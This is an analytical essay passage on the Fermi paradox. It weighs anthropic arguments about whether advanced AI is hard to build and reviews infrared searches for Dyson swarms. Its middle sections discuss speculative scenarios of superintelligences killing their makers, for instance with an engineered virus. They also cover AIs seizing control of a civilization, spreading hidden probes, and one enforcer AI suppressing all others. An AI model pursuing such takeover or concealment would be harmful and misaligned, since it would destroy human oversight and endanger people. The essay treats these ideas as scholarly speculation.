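where a is the rate at which civilizations reach our stage, p is the share that go on to expand, and k is a constant set by speed and cosmic history. Raising a helps at first, but once apk passes 1 the loss of space outweighs the extra births. At that peak, 37 percent of space is still free, and the number of observers like us is proportional to 1/p. A world where one civilization in a million expands can therefore hold 500,000 times as many of them as a world where every second one does.

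Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, found that if we start from extreme uncertainty about a, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of p by p itself. If easy AI means that half of all civilizations expand and hard AI means that one in a million does, a 95 percent probability of easy AI falls to about one in 26,000. A survey that finds no expanding civilizations doesn't change this result. An empty sky shows that expansions are rare, but under SIA, a small p already explains that rarity, with civilizations at our stage as common as the free space allows.

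But p covers everything that has to go right between our stage and expansion. Olson and Ord split it into independent hurdles and found that each looks harder in the same way under SIA. Extinction before AI would keep p small, as would superintelligences with no wish to expand. There might be, say, a 20 percent chance that superintelligences everywhere go unnoticed and leave other planets alone. If they do, they take no room from newcomers, so M can be just as large under easy AI as under hard AI. K then levels off at 0.2, and the 95 percent becomes 79 percent. The extreme figures therefore require near-certainty that superintelligence would expand visibly. They also assume that if AI is hard, civilizations cannot expand by other means. If one civilization in ten could spread without superintelligence, the factor of 500,000 would shrink to five.

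The hypotheses may not be independent either. SIA favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that if blind evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers should find it easier to build. To the extent that this argument works, SIA also favours worlds where AI is easier to build. The formulas above leave out this link, and nobody knows how strong it is.

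*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) applies SIA under the assumption that at least one civilization in 10,000 sends probes to other galaxies. SIA then implies that life is as common as the empty sky permits, with about one expanding civilization per 26 quadrillion Earth-like planets. On average, other civilizations would already hold 95 percent of the space our descendants could reach by the time they got there. This result resembles the grabby model's, but it does not rely on humans having appeared surprisingly early.

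Many philosophers distrust SIA because it can outweigh the evidence from almost any experiment. In a well-known example, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother testing the theories, since SIA already favours the one with more observers by a trillion to one. Olson called SIA the weakest part of the 2020 analysis.

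Olson and Ord propose a way to test this reasoning. SIA also favours slow expansion, by a factor of 1/v³, because slow expanders leave more room for observers like us. Someone who initially gives equal odds to top speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c should become 99.9 percent confident in the lower one. If engineers find that very fast probes are practical, that would count against the reasoning as a whole, including its pessimistic conclusion about p. However, a perfect survey that found no expanders would cancel the preference for low speeds without changing the conclusion about p, so the test would no longer work. Nobody has worked out how close existing surveys come to that.

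The main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen reference class. SSA favours worlds where a larger share of the class is in our position, not worlds that merely hold more observers, so the choice of class can decide the answer. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, found that if the class includes AIs, we should strongly expect no AI explosion. An explosion might create a trillion times as many observers as have lived so far, and the chance of being among those who came before it would then be about one in a trillion. If the class includes only humans, the conclusion reverses, because an explosion that soon ended human history would make our place in that history ordinary, whereas a long human future would make us improbably early. Of the three such principles Grace compared,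 only SSA gave a conclusion about extinction risk that changed with the parameters.

SSA is also a problem for the grabby model, which implicitly relies on SSA by treating our date as a random draw. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 with wide uncertainty about its parameters. Under SIA, Cook became almost certain that grabby civilizations will arise in the part of the universe our descendants could affect. Under SSA, with only civilizations like ours in the reference class, Cook was about 85 percent confident that none will. Humans look early only if there are many hard steps and planets around long-lived stars can host advanced life. Under SSA, our early date is already evidence against that combination, so the simplest response is to doubt it rather than add grabby aliens to explain why we are early. Cook's SSA result reverses for someone who is certain that such planets are suitable.

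### If SIA is right, are we simulated?

Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, argues that even if we accept SIA, it does not support the view that AI is hard to build. A civilization that controlled many galaxies could simulate people in our position, and a tiny fraction of its resources might produce far more of them than all the unsimulated planets. SIA favours whichever hypothesis contains the most observers like us, so it favours simulations over a universe where civilizations are common but fail to expand, by a trillion to one in Xu's example. Someone who accepts SIA should then conclude that we live in a simulation run by a civilization that did expand. Anyone able to simulate that many whole minds has nearly solved the problem of building advanced AI, so SIA would imply that advanced AI is feasible.

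The reply assumes that simulated people can have experiences like ours and that expanding civilizations would choose to create them. Under SIA, even a small probability that both are true matters a great deal. But a simulated sky is poor evidence about the real one, since its emptiness might reflect only what the simulators chose to include. If we instead assume that our world is the original one, simulated observers no longer count, and SIA again predicts that civilizations like ours rarely expand.

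## AI that stays home or cannot be seen

Superintelligence could be common even though the sky is silent. AIs might destroy their makers and then fail, have no use for other stars, or spread too faintly for anyone to notice. The first AI might also hold back all the others. Each possibility raises q, the chance of a silent sky when civilizations are common and AI is easy to build, and so weakens the case that AI is hard to build.

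### One exception is enough

Any of these explanations has to cover every civilization whose expansion we would have noticed. Suppose that 1,000 independent civilizations build superintelligence and each stays quiet with probability 0.99. The chance that all 1,000 stay quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. For a 50 percent chance that all of them stay quiet, each would have to do so with probability 0.9993. Sandberg and colleagues raised this objection in their work on the Drake equation, noting that the self-destruction of 99 percent of civilizations would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox.

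This calculation assumes we know what share of civilizations stay quiet. Someone who doesn't know might consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that all 1,000 stay quiet is then 1 in 1,001. That is still small, but it is more than 20 times higher than the result above because the true share might be very close to 1.

Independence fails altogether if something makes all the AIs behave alike. Let s be the probability of such a common cause, N the number of civilizations, and p the chance that each stays quiet without it. Then:

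q = s + (1 − s)p^N

As N grows, the second term approaches zero and q approaches s. If s is 0.1, q is about 10 percent whether there are a thousand civilizations or a million. Quiet AI can therefore reconcile an empty sky with AI being easy to build only to the extent that a common cause is plausible. Physics might make travel between stars impossible for everyone, all sufficiently intelligent AIs might reach the same policy by reasoning, or a single enforcer might impose a policy on all of them.

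### AI that destroys its makers and then fails

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI ends most civilizations before they can live on more than one planet. AI improves within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere may take centuries, so the danger arrives while the civilization still lives on one planet. Automated weapons might escalate a conflict into nuclear war, which would destroy the civilization and its AI. Or a superintelligence might kill its makers, for instance with an engineered virus.

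Garrett estimates that a typical civilization would transmit radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, the number of civilizations transmitting in our galaxy at any one time is about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, or one to two. Radio searches could easily miss so few.

If the war comes before superintelligence, the scenario is a form of hard AI. The virus scenario involves easy AI, but it faces Lewis's objection that a hostile superintelligence would be visible. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. For the sky to stay empty, the AI must therefore fail too, before it launches anything that could carry on without it. In a comment on Raiden (2016), *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a reader, turchin, pointed out that an AI might create self-copying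 probes before it crashed.

A short lifetime also explains the absence of expansion less well than it explains radio silence. Garrett's formula implies that a new civilization appears in our galaxy every 100 years, or 50 million over the past five billion years. Few would be alive at once, but a single surviving AI would have had time to cross the galaxy. The filter would therefore have to stop nearly all 50 million AIs as well as their makers. Lower estimates of how often life and intelligence arise would reduce that number, but then the rarity of civilizations would explain much of the absence.

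An AI might kill its makers before it could run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. Capable but short-sighted systems could often make this mistake. It is harder to believe that nearly every superintelligence would, since each would have good reason to secure its supplies first.

### AI with no use for other stars

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that long-lived machines may not be interested in expansion. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that living things got their drive to survive and compete from natural selection, which will not shape the evolution of machines. Electronic minds could last a billion years and spend that time in quiet contemplation.

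Ivliev describes a related proposal that the astrophysicist Sergey Popov published in May 2026. Popov expects civilizations to become too complex for their members to govern, so they will hand more and more decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would drop the project. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) adds that each further gain in material resources may bring less benefit, until colonizing whole galaxies is no longer worthwhile.

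However, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. With more matter and energy, an AI that values happiness can create more happy minds, and one that values knowledge can process and store more information. The argument is strong for open-ended goals like these but weaker for a goal that an AI can fully achieve at home, such as keeping one planet's inhabitants healthy.

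Even an AI with a modest goal might want backups, however. Ivliev says that sending them is rational when

pV > c

where p is the probability per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its survival, and c is the cost of the backups. The cost could be very low. At 4.5 × 10^13 joules each, sending one of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years would take 4.5 × 10^17 joules, about as much electricity as the world now uses in a day and a half. Launch losses and braking fuel would add to this, perhaps by a large factor, but a civilization with industry in space could still afford it.

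Ivliev's inequality assumes that backups remove the whole danger and create no new one. But copies that change over thousands of years could return as rivals, and an AI worried about this might prefer a single well-guarded home. Ivliev recommends strict limits on copying, which would reduce the risk only if they held across interstellar distances. The inequality therefore gives many AIs, though not all, a reason to spread, which is enough for the one-exception objection because it needs only one AI to do so.

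Popov's proposal avoids that objection only if AIs converge on the same policy. Good reasoning might lead them all to the same beliefs about physics and what travel would require, but two AIs with the same beliefs and different goals can choose differently. They would all stay home only if their goals also converged, or if the facts were so unfavourable that no common goal justified the trip. Rees and Livio's point has a similar weakness, because natural selection would resume once some AIs copied themselves with small variations.

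*We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, an online reply to Rees and Livio, argues that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would probably also want to expand afterwards. An AI might kill them only to protect a limited goal, but that would have to be the usual outcome to explain the empty sky. Rees and Livio's proposal doesn't depend on the AI killing anyone.

### AI that spreads quietly or waits

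Ivliev thinks a rational AI would expand, but discreetly. It would send small probes to selected stars, let them hibernate for long periods and limit how often they copied themselves. The probes would use little energy and leave living planets alone. Such a network could cover the galaxy without visibly changing any star.

Yet Ivliev would expect to find probes or traces of their work in the Solar System if even one old civilization within range had built AI-run industry that maintains and extends itself in space. The simplest explanation for their absence is that no such civilization arose, not that quiet machines surround us, since the alternatives require every such civilization to hold back or stay hidden. In this account, the main obstacle comes before a civilization can build such industry.

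That inference depends on how thoroughly we have searched for artifacts, and Ivliev himself calls the search underdeveloped. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from the results of natural processes. Ellery considers the Moon a better place to look, because visiting probes could have manufactured parts there. Nuclear reactors built from lunar materials would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, and the probes might have buried artifacts for later visitors to find. Until someone searches for such traces, the lack of any on record is only weak evidence against small, inactive probes.

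Another possibility is that the AIs have already expanded and are waiting. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In roughly 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to about 3 × 10^−30 degrees, and each joule will then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures. An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather resources early and wait until the universe had cooled to use them.

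This hypothesis explains the silence only if the gathering is brief and the sleepers leave the universe mostly unchanged. But the sleepers would also want to prevent waste, so the hypothesis predicts we should see less of any process that destroys resources useful for later computing. Starlight escaping into space looks like such a process, though the loss might be tolerable because turning hydrogen into helium releases less than 1 percent of its mass as energy.

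Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the physics. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, somewhere else, and the 10^30 figure depends on the assumption that this entropy must go into the background radiation. Today's universe has plenty of other places to put it. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a colder one can power the erasures and put the entropy into the colder object. The number of bits this can erase depends on how far the system is from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space.

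Until an AI has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up these differences, it therefore gains nothing by waiting. The cooling of space even gives it another reason to expand, because it can build a container from inert matter, trap some of today's radiation inside, and exploit the temperature difference that develops later. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model is crude and that the finite number of ways radiation can carry entropy might invalidate both sides of the argument.

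Their objection doesn't imply that active AIs would radiate detectable waste heat. In their model, the waste comes from releasing entropy into open space too early, so a careful AI might keep its waste heat in stores it controlled. But it would also want to control all accessible matter, and galaxies full of freely burning stars do not look as if anyone controls them.

### One AI that stops the rest

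Restraint is easier to explain if somebody enforces it. An AI that dominated its civilization could keep it small for millions of years, whether by lasting persuasion, by force or by killing everyone, but an AI that merely advised a civilization of many factions could not. Some people therefore see the empty sky as evidence that AI usually takes control. They conclude that we should not expect a stable future in which AI leaves people free to pursue unlimited growth.

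That conclusion does not follow, because an AI that dominates its civilization could keep it small but may not want to. If it wanted to expand, it would meet less resistance and might do so sooner. If each civilization produces its own ruler, every ruler has to choose restraint separately, and one exception is again enough to defeat the explanation. The argument also fails if civilizations are rare.

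If a single enforcer controlled the whole galaxy, the empty sky would not require every superintelligence to choose separately to stay home. The first one could spread quietly and prevent every later one from expanding, so only its own goals would matter. The aestivation hypothesis needs something similar, because dormant civilizations have to protect their resources from newcomers. Sandberg and colleagues note that the easiest policy would be to prevent newcomers from evolving, but our existence rules that out. The enforcer would have to limit our technology later or bring us into its own system. Its machines would presumably have to be close enough to act before an AI from Earth could spread, but nobody can test for them if they stay hidden until then.

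An enforcer in one galaxy still would not silence other galaxies. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, millions of galaxies are close enough that expansion from them could have reached us by now. If each had its own first AI, the silence would require millions of restrained enforcers. A single enforcer could replace them only by spreading between galaxies before any rival did, so it would have to expand extremely successfully without leaving a visible trace.

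### What infrared surveys have ruled out

Machines that run on starlight must eventually give off the energy as heat. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this heat around other stars. Any swarm of solar collectors around a star counts as a Dyson sphere, even if it doesn't form a solid shell. At a few hundred degrees above absolute zero, the collectors would glow mainly in the mid-infrared. Astronomers express the limits from their surveys as a covering fraction, the share of a star's light that the collectors intercept.

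Early searches of whole galaxies set only loose limits. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) examined about 100,000 extended objects from NASA's WISE satellite and found no galaxy with more than 85 percent of its starlight converted to waste heat. In 2016, B. C. Lacki searched about three million galaxies, but only for the extreme case of a galaxy completely enclosed and almost as cold as the background radiation, and found none.

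*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang and colleagues, January 2026) used about 20,000 galaxies to set limits of 1.7 to 2.9 percent on the covering fraction. These limits are less strict than they look. The method divides a typical limit on waste heat by the brightness of a galaxy like the Milky Way, so it does not give the covering fraction of any particular galaxy. It also excludes galaxies whose infrared colours suggest rapid star formation or a feeding black hole, though a swarm could produce the same colours.

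*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) covers only 129 nearby galaxies but models each one's stars, dust and central black hole. A swarm of collectors would dim a galaxy's starlight and add infrared heat, and modelling all the light together can check whether the two changes match. To test the method, Curtis and colleagues prepared 1,419 spectra, most with a simulated swarm added. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that covered 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. They found no evidence of a swarm in any of the real galaxies. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms that intercept a quarter of their light.

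Because these galaxies are nearby, the result is mainly evidence about AIs that fill their own galaxy and then stop or spread slowly to others. A fast-expanding AI that had taken over most of the galaxies in the sample would probably have reached us too.

Searches around single stars have produced candidates, but most now have an ordinary explanation or show signs of one. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and selected seven red dwarfs with unexplained infrared light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), also in *Project Hephaistos*, added three more candidates. If Dyson spheres caused the infrared light, each would block about 6 to 17 percent of its star's light. However, the WISE infrared telescope cannot separate objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart at the relevant wavelengths, so a dusty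 galaxy far behind a star can make the star seem too bright in the infrared.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) examined two candidates with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked nine using older images and reviewed earlier radio observations of the tenth.

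| Candidates | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | Webb found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star | Explained |
| G | Radio observations found a galaxy with a feeding black hole beside the star | Explained |
| B and C | Radio source near B, infrared companion near C | Significant contamination |
| A | Nearby radio source | Suggestive evidence of contamination |
| F, H and J | Small position shifts or possible interlopers | Marginal evidence of contamination |
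| I | No obvious interloper in existing images | Unexplained |

A galaxy could also explain the extra light from candidate I. Ren and colleagues found no obvious contamination of candidate I or candidate D in the older images, but Webb showed that a galaxy supplied D's extra light. Even the full sample of five million stars covers only about one in every 50,000 stars in the Milky Way.

These surveys would miss an AI with modest energy needs. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. An AI that used a billion times as much would need only 0.005 percent of the sun's output, far less than any of the candidates appeared to intercept. Dormant probes, sleeping AIs and a watchful enforcer could use even less. Very cold swarms could also go undetected, since the strictest limits from Curtis and colleagues apply only to swarms more than about 100 degrees above absolute zero. An AI might also build around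 red dwarfs, which are numerous and long-lived but contribute little of a galaxy's light, although enclosing enough of them would change the galaxy's colour.

Larger surveys will mainly help detect AIs that use a great deal of energy. When a survey of N galaxies finds no swarms, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of galaxies with a detectable swarm is about 3/N. Curtis and colleagues hope to extend their search to roughly 10 million galaxies. If they found no swarms, and their method could reliably detect those covering a quarter of a galaxy's starlight, the limit for swarms that large would be about three galaxies in 10 million. An AI that used a thousandth of its galaxy's light could still go undetected in any of the galaxies surveyed.
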